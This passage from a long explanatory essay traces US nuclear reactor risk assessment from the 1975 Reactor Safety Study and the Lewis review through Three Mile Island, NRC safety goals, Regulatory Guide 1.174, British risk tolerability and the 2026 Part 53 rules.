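The team defended such rough data by arguing that a very small probability can be wrong by a factor of ten and still be useful. That is reasonable for judging whether meltdowns happen closer to once in 100 reactor-years or once in 100,000, but less reasonable for ranking two plants whose estimates differ by a factor of three. The team also reported that its estimates for whole systems closely matched experience wherever records existed. This was progress, because earlier estimates had usually been far too optimistic, but these comparisons could not test the estimate for the accident as a whole.

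The fault trees included human error as well as equipment failure. The team considered mistakes by operators and in testing and maintenance, and checked whether the same person could make the same mistake on several supposedly separate pieces of equipment. In many cases human error contributed more than hardware to a system's failure probability, and in some a single human action dominated it.

The team said common causes of failure were the most uncertain part of its work. Where one system's failure was certain to disable another, the analysts set the probability of the second failure to one. They searched the fault trees for shared parts, operators and surroundings, and had engineers re-examine the most important sequences for missed connections. For some of the remaining connections, they used a formula that later caused much trouble.

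They left out sabotage because they found no convincing way to estimate its probability. They conceded that nobody could prove the list of sequences complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed an important one.

### What the team found

For Level 3, the team calculated the harm from 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population. It used hourly weather records from six sites and census data for 68 sites. "Early deaths" here means deaths within about a year of the accident.

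| Outcome | One reactor, per year | 100 reactors, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

The core-melt estimate surprised the study's sponsor. Experts had been repeating "one in a million" since the 1950s, and in May 1973 Rasmussen had won over the commissioners with a rough estimate of one in a million for a melt with serious health effects. The August 1974 draft put core melt at one in 17,000, and the final report put it at one in 20,000, about 50 times the traditional figure. A team that only wanted to please its sponsor would probably not have published such a high estimate.

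The predicted consequences were much more reassuring. The study estimated that only about one core melt in 150 would kill ten or more people soon afterward, and that the most likely core melt would kill nobody and do less than $1 million of damage outside the plant. The team expected molten fuel to breach the containment eventually, usually by melting through the concrete floor, but thought the soil would then trap most of the radioactive material. The worst accident in the calculations would cause 3,300 early deaths, with a probability of about one in a billion per reactor-year.

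Engineers cared most about the finding that minor mishaps made up most of the risk, as GE had warned. Garrick lists transients, small losses of coolant and human error as the main contributors. A transient is any disturbance that requires the reactor to shut down, such as a loss of outside power. All of these happen more often than the rupture of the largest pipe, and any of them can still destroy the core if the systems for removing decay heat then fail.

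The analysis also exposed specific weaknesses. According to Lewis and colleagues, the largest contributor to core melt in the pressurized-water plant was a problem with a check valve, which lets water flow only one way. The problem had been dealt with at the affected reactors by 1978. A list of accident sequences is useful even if its frequency estimates are poor, because an engineer can fix the valve without knowing whether the total frequency of core melt is one in 20,000 or one in 5,000.

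The public mostly saw the study's executive summary, which graphed nuclear accidents beside airplane crashes, dam failures and hurricanes. It compared the chance that 100 reactors would cause an accident with 1,000 deaths to the chance of a meteor doing the same. The nuclear curve came from a model rather than a long record like that of airplane crashes. The graphs also counted only early deaths. For an accident with a frequency of one in a million per reactor-year, the study predicted fewer than ten early deaths but about 170 additional cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. Although that increase would be hard to detect among ten million people who would have about 17,000 cancers a year anyway, it would total thousands of cases.

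### The Lewis review

In March 1977, after hearings in the House of Representatives, Morris Udall complained to the NRC that the study had given a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC appointed seven reviewers under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The reviewers included past critics and defenders of the study. They worked for a year and reported in September 1978.

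Lewis and colleagues could not tell whether the study's core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study understated the uncertainty. It put its results within a factor of five either way, which for core melt means between one in 4,000 and one in 100,000. The reviewers thought five was too small but declined to give a figure of their own. Lewis said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

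Errors in both directions made it hard to judge whether the study overstated or understated the risk overall. The risk looked larger because the study gave operators little credit for improvising during an accident, as they had done during the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and because many uncertain inputs carried over the regulators' habitual pessimism. Weak treatment of failures with a common cause probably made the risk look smaller. The reviewers also doubted the study's conclusion that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk.

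The most precise criticism concerned the formula for common causes, which the study called the square-root bounding model. The analysts made a low estimate and a high estimate of a joint failure, multiplied them, and took the square root. One case was the failure of three neighboring control rods, the devices that stop the chain reaction. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 demands. If the rods fail independently, all three fail together with a probability of

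10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹².

If one failure in a hundred takes the others with it, the probability is

10⁻² × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶.

The square root of 10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶ is 10⁻⁹, and the study used that figure.

The reviewers wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." They considered the low estimate absurd because it assumed away the problem in question, yet including it lowered the answer by a factor of 1,000. An ordinary average of the two estimates would have been about 5×10⁻⁷, or 500 times higher. There was no engineering reason to prefer one kind of average over the other. The reviewers would have preferred to state a range and carry it through the rest of the calculation. They mention that a later estimate of how likely the whole shutdown system was to fail, based partly on a real fault at a German reactor, was four to five times the study's. The wider dispute over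 failures to shut down was still going on.

They also objected to applying results from two plants to 98 others without allowing for differences between them. Peach Bottom, for example, had an automatic trip for its recirculation pumps, which cut the calculated probability of a core melt after a failed shutdown by a factor of ten. Many reactors lacked this trip in 1975.

Several other complaints were less serious than they might seem. The reviewers accepted the use of expert opinion for individual steps, as long as the analysts labeled it and the experts knew the equipment. They thought that forcing nearly all the data into one type of statistical curve had probably caused errors of no more than a factor of two or three. They called another statistical adjustment "plain wrong," although it had made the risk look larger. But they found the whole report so hard to follow that outsiders could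 not check it properly, and they considered peer review the only real protection against mistakes in such work.

Six of the seven were confident that the method was sound and that the NRC should use it more widely. Frank von Hippel doubted that it could ever give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could show. Large commercial plants had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. That record was still compatible with a rate of one melt per 100 reactor-years, at which the chance of seeing none in 300 is about 5% (e⁻³). Only the analysis supported a rate as low as one per 20,000.

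The reviewers trusted the comparisons between sequences more than the totals. An error that affects every sequence in the same way changes the total but not the ranking, so a regulator can still use the analysis to decide where to look. On this point they criticized the NRC more than Rasmussen. Three years earlier, the study had identified transients, small leaks and human error as important, but the agency had not adjusted its research or inspections accordingly.

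### The partial disavowal of January 1979

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded on January 18, 1979, in its *NRC Statement on Risk Assessment and the Reactor Safety Study Report* (1979). It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, agreed that the peer review had been inadequate, and warned against uncritical use of the study's absolute risk figures. But it supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulatory decisions and gave its staff detailed instructions for using the method.

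Newspapers reported only the first half of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) decision. The *New York Times* headline was "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study." Many NRC staff seem to have understood the decision the same way. Tom Murley, who had worked on the safety study's early planning and later ran the NRC's reactor regulation office, recalls in Wellock's short history for the NRC, *The Reactor Safety Study*, that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff." That effect lasted about two months, until the accident at Three Mile Island.

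## Three Mile Island: what each method had foreseen

At four in the morning on March 28, 1979, the main feedwater pumps stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2, a pressurized-water reactor near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor, designed by Babcock & Wilcox, was running at 97% of full power. President Carter appointed John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to lead a commission to investigate the accident. The commission published *The Need for Change* in October 1979. The NRC hired Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer, who published his findings with George Frampton in *Three Mile Island* (1980).

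### The first two and a half hours

Feedwater carries heat away from the reactor as it boils in a steam generator. When it stopped flowing, the plant responded normally. The water in the reactor's cooling circuit grew hotter and expanded, which raised the pressure. Within seconds, a relief valve opened at the top of the pressurizer, a tank partly filled with steam that cushions pressure changes in the circuit. The control rods dropped and stopped the chain reaction.

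After about 13 seconds the pressure had fallen far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had shut. The light going out meant only that the electric signal to open the valve had ended. There was no direct indicator of the valve's position.

The emergency feedwater pumps had also started, but somebody had left the valves on both their lines shut, probably after a test. An operator discovered the closed valves eight minutes into the accident. This was a common-cause failure, because the closed valves had disabled every backup pump at once. The Kemeny Commission thought the delay distracted the operators but made little difference to the outcome.

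Two minutes into the accident, the falling pressure started the high-pressure emergency cooling pumps, which began forcing about 1,000 gallons a minute into the circuit. That was the right response to a leak. About two and a half minutes later, the operators shut off one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

They did this because the water level in the pressurizer was rising. The reactor vessel had no level gauge, so operators judged the amount of water in the whole circuit from the pressurizer level, which is normally a fair guide. But steam was escaping through the stuck valve at the top of the pressurizer, which lowered the pressure and made water elsewhere in the circuit boil. The steam from this boiling pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level there rose while the circuit emptied. The operators had learned in training never to let the pressurizer fill completely,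 because a circuit with no steam cushion is hard to control and easy to damage.

Other instruments pointed to a leak. The pressure was falling when it should have been rising, and the pipe beyond the relief valve was hot. But the valve had been leaking slightly for weeks, so a hot pipe seemed normal. The gauge for the tank that collected the leaking water was on the back of the control panel. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones.

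The main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping a mixture of water and steam. The operators shut down two of them 73 minutes into the accident and the other two at 100 minutes. The top of the core was soon out of the water. At 6:22, someone closed a backup valve behind the stuck one. By then the circuit had lost more than a third of its water, and the crew did not restore steady cooling until that evening.

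About half the core melted. Engineers learned this only in the 1980s, when they got cameras and drills into the vessel, so neither Kemeny nor Rogovin knew it. About 20 tons of molten material had flowed to the bottom of the steel vessel, but the vessel did not fail. Kemeny's commission estimated that the most exposed member of the public received 70 millirems, less than most Americans get from natural sources in a year. The average for the two million people within 50 miles was about one millirem.

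### What the design basis covered

The emergency pumps were large enough. Kemeny's commission concluded that if the operators had left them running, the accident would have been a minor inconvenience for the owner. The deterministic analysis had therefore been right about the equipment. It had also included small breaks, as the rule required, but it assumed that the pumps would keep running once started.

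That assumption reflected what regulators considered their job. The NRC's *No Undue Risk*, a history of safety improvements at operating plants, says that regulation before 1979 focused on unlikely but dangerous accidents caused by hardware failures, with no comprehensive framework for how companies ran their plants. Kemeny's commission blamed the focus on large pipe breaks in particular. The industry and its regulators had studied these accidents most thoroughly, but operators matter least in them, because a large break happens too fast for people to respond and equipment has to deal with it automatically. A small leak leaves time for operators to help or do harm.

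The single-failure criterion did not help either, because it covers only one failed component. At Three Mile Island, the feedwater stopped, the relief valve stuck open, the emergency feedwater was blocked, and operators then throttled the one system that was working. The relief valve was also outside the strictest quality rules, because the industry did not class it as safety-related when there was a backup valve behind it. The backup valve was not classed as safety-related either, because the relief valve was in front of it. Each classification is defensible alone, but together they left nobody with a strong duty to ensure that the leak could be stopped.

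The containment is the best evidence for the design-basis method. Its designers had sized it for the steam from a large break, at a pressure of about 60 pounds per square inch. During the accident, nearly half the cladding overheated and reacted with steam, far more than the 1% that the emergency cooling rule allows. That afternoon, hydrogen from this reaction burned inside the containment and raised the pressure to 28 pounds. The designers had not planned for that much hydrogen, but the strength they had specified for a large break was enough to withstand the burn.

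This also supports Clifford Beck's argument against GE that lines of defense should be of different kinds. In 1979 the operators disabled the cooling with a few switches, but they could not have disabled a concrete building that way.

The result depended partly on the plant's design. The NRC acknowledges that the Mark I, a relatively small containment that GE supplied with many of its boiling-water reactors, proved susceptible to damage from burning gases. The containment at Three Mile Island also never had to stop molten fuel, because the reactor vessel held it. It did leak for the first few hours, because its automatic seals were designed to respond to pressure inside the building, not to the start of emergency cooling. Pumps therefore moved radioactive water to a neighboring building, and most of the gas that escaped came from there. Very little of the dangerous iodine got out, largely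 because it stayed dissolved in water.

### In what sense the Reactor Safety Study foresaw it

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian writes that the accident saved the reputation of the Reactor Safety Study, which had predicted that small leaks and operator error would contribute significantly to the risk of a meltdown. The study was right about the kind of accident, since Three Mile Island was a transient that turned into a small leak. This was more than luck, because the study had ranked such accidents as a greater risk than a large break when most experts did not.

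The study did not predict the accident at Three Mile Island. The pressurized-water reactor it analyzed was Surry, a Westinghouse design whose steam generators hold a lot of water. Three Mile Island had Babcock & Wilcox steam generators, which hold much less and can boil dry within a couple of minutes of losing feedwater. Pressure in the reactor then rises quickly, so the relief valve opens more often and has more chances to stick. This difference illustrates why Lewis and colleagues had objected to applying results from two plants to 98 others.

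It also did not foresee how the operators would go wrong. Its fault trees included people who forgot a step or left a valve in the wrong position, as happened with the emergency feedwater valves, but did not really cover people who misunderstood the situation and deliberately turned off working equipment. The accident nominally followed an event-tree branch on which emergency cooling fails, but the probability on that branch came mostly from broken pumps and maintenance errors. To include what happened, an analyst would have had to work out what the pressurizer gauge would show during a leak at the top of the pressurizer, and then how a trained operator would respond.

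The study's frequencies did a little better. Kemeny's commission concluded from them that an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected during the more than 400 reactor-years American plants had run. That conclusion is fair for a leak through a stuck valve, but not for a melted core. At the study's estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt in 400 reactor-years is 2%. At the pessimistic end of its range, one in 4,000, the chance is about 10%. One accident is too little evidence to tell which figure is right, although it fits the reviewers' complaint that the range was too narrow.

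The study gave the NRC good reason to pay more attention to small leaks and operators, but no specific warning. Acting on the general finding might have been enough. The agency had not done so, and Lewis and colleagues had complained about this six months before the accident.

### The same valve at Davis-Besse

The specific warning came from Davis-Besse, another Babcock & Wilcox plant, in Ohio, where a relief valve stuck open on September 24, 1977. The NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1* (1977) traces the event to a false signal that closed a feedwater valve and cut off the water to one steam generator. The relief valve opened and closed nine times, then stuck open. Within six minutes the water in the cooling circuit had reached its boiling point, and the pressurizer level rose to its maximum. The operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. After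 20 to 25 minutes, one of them realized that the relief valve was open and shut the backup valve.

Davis-Besse was running at only 9% of full power, so its fuel was producing perhaps a tenth as much decay heat as the fuel at Three Mile Island. The lower heat and the quicker diagnosis prevented any damage. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, argues in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the Three Mile Island crew did what their training had taught them. He has an interest in the question because his own crew made the same mistake. But the fact that crews at two plants made it for the same reason suggests that the problem was in the training and instruments more than in the individuals.

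Several people understood this before the accident, according to Kemeny's commission:

- Bert Dunn, who managed emergency cooling analysis at Babcock & Wilcox, wrote in February 1978 that the same event at full power could have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. He wanted the company to tell its customers not to shut off the pumps until they were sure that the water was well below boiling. Colleagues worried that this might overfill the circuit, the question went unanswered, and the company sent no instruction.
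- Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, studied very small leaks in these reactors and concluded that the pressurizer level was an unreliable guide. Babcock & Wilcox received his analysis in the spring of 1978.
- James Creswell, an NRC inspector, pursued his worries about Davis-Besse for more than a year. He finally took them to two of the agency's commissioners six days before the accident.

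The NRC did circulate a description of the event, including the fall in pressure from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes, but filed it under "Valve malfunctions." That heading would have led readers to check their valves. The more important lesson was about operators, and it needed a different heading and probably a different reader. The valve failure was hardly a surprise by then, either. Kemeny's commission counted 11 earlier failures of such valves, nine of which left the valve open.

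Neither method included a procedure for learning from a harmless event like the one at Davis-Besse. The deterministic analysis was complete once the plant had its license, and the Reactor Safety Study was a single project that had ended two years before the event. Nobody at the NRC or the manufacturer was responsible for working out how such an event would have gone at full power and making sure that the operators of every similar plant learned the result.

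### Was it a "normal accident"?

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who had written a paper for Kemeny's commission, thought that better analysis could not have solved the problem. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent.

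Three Mile Island was Perrow's main example. Thirteen seconds after the accident began, the plant had lost its feedwater, its emergency feedwater was blocked, its relief valve was stuck, and the indicator light was misleading. Each fault was minor, and the designers had provided for each one separately. Perrow argued that nobody could have anticipated the combination and that the operators' actions look like errors only in hindsight. If he is right, event trees cannot solve the problem, because analysts do not think to draw the dangerous combinations.

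Andrew Hopkins, also a sociologist, replied in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001) that it was not, and that ordinary management failures explain it, especially failures to pass on information. Davis-Besse is the strongest evidence for this. It is hard to argue that no one could have anticipated a combination that had occurred 18 months earlier at a plant from the same manufacturer. The two events were not identical, but in both a valve stuck, a gauge reading rose, and operators cut back the pumps, which is the sequence that destroyed the core at Three Mile Island.

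Perrow argued that organizations receive a great many warnings and can tell only afterward which ones mattered. That is often true, and it might excuse people who skimmed a notice about a faulty valve. It is less convincing for Dunn's memo, which described the mechanism, the likely damage and the remedy. Hopkins seems to be right about this accident, but Perrow's general claim may still hold, because one foreseeable accident does not show that analysts can foresee them all.

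The disagreement affects what a regulator should do. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power. Kemeny's commission also called an accident like this one "eventually inevitable," but only given the poor training, confusing control rooms and ignored experience it had found, which people could fix. It recommended continuing studies of the probability and consequences of accidents, including meltdowns, with particular attention to small leaks, multiple failures and human error. Rogovin and Frampton wanted the NRC to look beyond the design-basis accidents and rely much more on quantitative risk analysis when it reviewed designs. Both reports appeared within a year and a half of the Lewis review. The accident had given the NRC's staff a reason to use quantitative risk analysis, which many of them thought the agency had just rejected.

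## Safety goals and risk-informed regulation

Seven weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recommended that the NRC consider numerical safety goals. A safety goal is a level of risk that a regulator treats as low enough. The law required "adequate protection" of the public without defining it, and the agency had licensed plants without stating how much risk remained. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* reports that the committee expected engineering judgment to remain the main basis for many decisions, but thought that numbers could provide a standard for that judgment.

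The committee proposed a trial set of goals in October 1980. It compared nuclear power with coal, estimating that coal pollution would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. It suggested a ceiling of 10 delayed cancer deaths, and a goal of fewer than two, for a nuclear plant producing the same amount of electricity. It also counted many early deaths in one accident as somewhat worse than the same number spread over many accidents.

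Chauncey Starr, who had moved to the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, wanted to rely more on plant owners. He argued that protecting their investment would often require more safety than the public demanded. He conceded that the NRC would still have to mandate anything that protects the public but not the plant, such as a containment.

### The goals of 1986

After two workshops, two drafts and a two-year trial, the commissioners adopted their safety goals in August 1986. In words, the goals are that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and that their risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways of generating electricity. Two numerical objectives support them:

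- For an average person living within a mile of the plant boundary, the risk of early death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents.
- For people living within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Analysts usually put the first limit at 5×10⁻⁷ per year (one in two million), which implies that an American's yearly risk of dying in an accident is about one in 2,000. They put the second at 2×10⁻⁶ per year (one in 500,000), because the yearly risk of dying of cancer is about one in 500. The commissioners thought an increase of 0.1% was low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason to worry, and added that a somewhat higher risk would not necessarily be significant.

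Both numbers concern the risk to an average individual, which does not depend on how many people live nearby, so a plant beside a town can meet them as easily as one surrounded by a few farms. The objectives also do not cover contaminated land. NRC staff pointed out in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown how much such contamination could matter to a society. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, most of the advisory committee wanted to explore changing the rules to cover economic damage, but the commissioners chose only to update their guidance on costs and benefits. The 1983 draft excluded sabotage because there was no basis for measuring its risk.

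Chilk's memorandum *Implementation of the Safety Goals* (1990), which records the commissioners' decisions, explains that they had hoped to increase public confidence by defining what was safe enough. But the goals are a policy, not a regulation. The commissioners wanted the staff to use them to judge whether the rules as a whole were adequate, not to decide whether a particular plant should have a license. They thought the uncertainties in PRA were still too large for that.

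### From health risks to working limits

Comparing a plant directly with the health objectives requires a Level 3 PRA, the least certain kind. The NRC therefore uses two substitutes, core damage frequency and large early release frequency, which don't require modeling harm to people nearby. Large early release frequency is the frequency of accidents in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby have had time to evacuate or take shelter.

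For early deaths, the calculation multiplies the frequency of a large early release by the probability that such a release kills an average person living within a mile. The result must not exceed 5×10⁻⁷ per year. If the frequency is 10⁻⁵ per year, that probability can be as high as

5×10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻⁵ = 0.05, or one in 20.

This is an average over everyone living around the plant, and the wind would carry most of the material away from many of them. In 1997 the staff estimated from existing PRAs that a limit of 10⁻⁵ would meet the objective without being needlessly strict. If every large release killed everyone within a mile, the limit would have to be 20 times lower.

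The same calculation for cancer starts from core damage. At 10⁻⁴ per year, the average person within 10 miles can have a probability of fatal cancer, given that the core is damaged, of up to

2×10⁻⁶ ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 0.02, or one in 50.

Most core damage accidents should do far less harm than this, because the containment should hold. If it held in nine accidents out of ten, the plant would exceed the objective only if the tenth gave the average neighbor more than a 20% chance of fatal cancer. A core damage limit of 10⁻⁴ is therefore probably stricter than the cancer objective requires.

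The limit of one in 10,000 predates this derivation. The advisory committee proposed it in 1980, along with a separate limit on large releases after a melt. It wanted both because sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures made it doubt that anyone could show with much confidence that melts were far rarer than one in 10,000. An industry group proposed the same number so that accidents as serious as Three Mile Island would happen only once in several decades across all American plants. The commissioners included the limit in their 1983 draft, left it out of the 1986 policy, and in 1990 called it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark."

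The release limit took longer to settle. The 1986 policy suggested that a large release should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define "large." The staff spent years on a definition, concluded in 1993 that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and got the commissioners' permission to stop. Two years later, an industry guide introduced large early release frequency, and the NRC adopted it with a limit of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. A plant with a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ meets that limit if no more than one core damage accident in ten leads to a large early release.

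The advisory committee had wanted a third objective, for how well a plant's staff runs it, because the calculations mostly describe the design and Three Mile Island had shown that operation matters too. The committee admitted that such an objective would be a major undertaking. The commissioners agreed that good operation was vital but thought it could not be quantified in the same way, and told their own staff to treat it as a major source of uncertainty.

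### Examining the plants one by one

In 1990 the NRC published NUREG-1150, a study of severe accident risks at five plants. It reexamined Surry and Peach Bottom, the two plants in the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, and added Sequoyah, Grand Gulf and Zion. Newer methods had removed some of the earlier study's pessimism, and analysts had found more ways for operators to recover partway through an accident. But they had also found kinds of failure that were less well recognized in 1975, including hidden dependencies between systems.

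One of these involved the seals on the main coolant pumps, which keep reactor water from leaking out along the pump shafts. The seals need cooling, so they can overheat and leak if a plant loses all its electric power. The pumps that would normally replace the lost water have no power either. A fault tree that treats the leak and the loss of the pumps as independent greatly underestimates the likelihood of this accident. At Surry, seal leaks and losses of outside power were the largest contributors to the risk of core damage from earthquakes, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006).

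Five plants could not represent all the others. Lewis and colleagues had made the same objection when the Reactor Safety Study used only two. In November 1988, the NRC asked every license holder to look for weaknesses specific to its plant and, where necessary, fix them by changing equipment or procedures. It did not require PRA, but most owners used it. Most had finished by 1995, though their PRAs varied in quality.

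The Union of Concerned Scientists criticized the inconsistency of such studies. Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two plants in Tennessee, have the same Westinghouse design and the same owner, yet an accident at Watts Bar was first estimated to be about 13 times as likely. After recalculation, the ratio fell to two. Site details can produce real differences between sister plants, but the first ratio fell so far that it probably reflected the analysts' choices more than the plants. A regulator should therefore be careful about treating a plant estimated at 3×10⁻⁵ as safer than one at 6×10⁻⁵. The studies can still help find a bad seal or a missing backup.

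In August 1995, the commissioners issued a policy statement on the use of PRA. They wanted the agency to use it more in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed, "in a manner that complements the NRC's deterministic approach" and supports defense in depth. The staff could use PRA to remove unnecessary requirements as well as to propose new ones.

### One decision under Regulatory Guide 1.174

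The main practical result of the 1995 policy is the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (third revision, 2018). It covers plant owners who want to change something on which their license depends. Under its five principles, the change must comply with existing rules (unless the owner is asking for an exemption), preserve defense in depth, keep sufficient safety margins, and add at most a small risk, and the owner must monitor the effects afterward.

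For the risk, the guide compares the calculated increase per reactor-year with these ranges:

| Increase in core damage frequency | Increase in large early release frequency | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | Considers the change, usually without needing the plant's total |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Considers it only if the totals are below 10⁻⁴ for core damage and 10⁻⁵ for release |
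| Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | Does not normally consider it |

Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 3×10⁻⁵ and two emergency diesel generators. Its license lets it run for three days while one is under repair. The owner wants to extend this limit to 14 days and expects to need the full time about once a year.

The extra 11 days are 3% of a year. With invented numbers, the plant loses outside power 0.05 times a year, the remaining generator fails two times in 100, and in one such blackout out of 15 nobody restores power before the core is damaged. The added core damage frequency is about

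0.05 × 0.03 × 0.02 × 1/15 = 0.000002 per year, or 2×10⁻⁶.

The total rises from 3×10⁻⁵ to 3.2×10⁻⁵. The increase is in the middle range and the total is below 10⁻⁴, so the NRC can consider the request. The change must also pass the release test. If one core damage accident in ten leads to a large early release, the change adds 2×10⁻⁷, for a total of 3.2×10⁻⁶, and passes.

Reviewers then ask how easily the result could change. The remaining generator would have to fail one time in ten, five times as often as assumed, before the increase reached 10⁻⁵. That margin is reassuring if the plant's test records are good, but less so if the PRA omits fires or earthquakes. In that case, the owner must show that including them would not change the decision. The guide's boundaries between ranges are approximate, so an increase of 9×10⁻⁶ does not automatically pass and one of 1.1×10⁻⁵ does not automatically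 fail.

The safety margins come from the deterministic analysis, in which one generator must still power enough pumps to keep the cladding below 2,200°F after the largest pipe breaks. The longer repair time does not affect this calculation, so the margins are unchanged.

Defense in depth is harder to satisfy. While one generator is under repair, a single failure of the other would leave the plant without emergency power. The guide allows temporary conditions like this, but the owner must justify extending them. A reviewer would want to know whether the second generator could have the same fault as the first, and might require a test of the second before the repair begins. The owner could bring in a portable generator as a precaution. Afterward, the owner would have to track how reliable the generators were and how long the repairs actually took.

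Suppose the owner now wants to scrap the second generator permanently and rely on a portable one that workers would connect in an emergency. Even if the PRA again gave an increase of 2×10⁻⁶, the NRC would probably refuse. The plant would lose a permanent backup and depend on workers connecting the portable generator correctly under pressure, and the guide warns against relying too heavily on procedures and programs in place of equipment. The change would also conflict with the General Design Criteria, which require onsite emergency power that still works after a single failure.

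The NRC acknowledges that it could have allowed larger increases and still met the legal standard of adequate protection. It chose a stricter policy because of the uncertainties and because new safety problems keep appearing even in a mature industry.

Small increases can also accumulate. Twenty changes like the first one would more than double this plant's core damage frequency, from 3×10⁻⁵ to 7×10⁻⁵, even though each would pass the test for core damage. Under the guide, the NRC and the owner should therefore track the cumulative effect.

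### Britain's bands of tolerable risk

In 1980 the American committee proposed pairing each upper limit with a lower goal and asking plants between the two to reduce risk as far as was reasonable. The NRC dropped this structure, but Britain adopted a very similar one. Its Health and Safety Executive, then the nuclear regulator's parent body, described the scheme in 1988 in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*.

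The scheme has three bands. For a member of the public, a risk of death above about one in 10,000 per year is intolerable except in extraordinary circumstances. A risk below about one in a million per year is broadly acceptable, and the regulator does not usually press for further reductions. A risk between these limits is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable," which means adopting every further precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

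The American objectives for early death and cancer are close to the bottom of the British middle band. The two countries differ more in who bears the burden of proof over a safety improvement. In Britain, the operator must show why a further precaution is not worth its cost. In the United States, if a plant already provides adequate protection, the NRC must show that a new requirement would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost.

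In the diesel generator example, a British regulator would also ask whether keeping the three-day limit would cost the owner grossly more than avoiding the added risk is worth. This test keeps pressure on plants that are already fairly safe to improve, but its result is harder to predict because people can argue at length about what is reasonable.

### Part 53: risk evaluation at the center

K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes probabilistic risk assessment as largely complementary under the NRC's older licensing rules but central under its newest ones, Part 53. Applicants under Part 53 use it to decide which equipment matters most to safety and to plan for emergencies and security. The new rules took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, and are optional, so a company can still apply under the older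 ones.

Applicants also propose their own risk measures and the levels they intend to meet, partly because core damage frequency was designed for water-cooled reactors with solid fuel. In some new designs the fuel is dissolved in molten salt, so it is unclear what "core damage" would mean. While the rule was a draft, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance was still trying to build agreement on the basis for such measures (*Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, 2024).

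The NRC's *Part 53* lets applicants evaluate risk using PRA, other systematic methods, or a combination. The rule also drops the single-failure criterion, on the grounds that the criterion does not account for how much a component matters to safety. The NRC relies instead on risk evaluation, defense in depth and monitoring of plant performance.

The argument for these changes is strongest for reactors that differ most from existing ones, because their designers previously had to request exemptions from rules written for water-cooled plants. According to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026), an NRC official expects the agency to approve designs in 18 months or less and application costs to fall by half or more. A draft NRC analysis from 2023 estimated that, with a single applicant, the company and the agency would together save $53.6 million to $68.2 million. Both forecasts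 come from the agency that wrote the rule. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* warns that delays could offset the intended efficiencies.

Some commenters complained that earlier drafts were too rigid, and the NRC says it has addressed many of these complaints. A more serious worry is that Part 53 relies most on risk estimates for the reactors with the least operating experience. Analysts of existing plants have decades of records on pumps and valves, yet their risk estimates for sister plants still differed by a factor of 13. For a new coolant or fuel, analysts will have to base more of the inputs on judgment, and they are more likely to miss an important way for the plant to fail.

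Dropping the single-failure criterion adds to this problem, because reviewers can apply that criterion, though it is crude, without any failure data. Letting applicants choose their own measures may also make designs harder to compare, and applicants have an incentive to pick measures on which their designs do well. The NRC still has to accept those measures, and Part 53 still requires defense in depth. Much will depend on whether reviewers are willing to insist on a backup when an applicant's calculation suggests that the plant doesn't need one. Their willingness may soon matter for conventional reactors too, because the NRC's July 2026 proposal would loosen the older rules.

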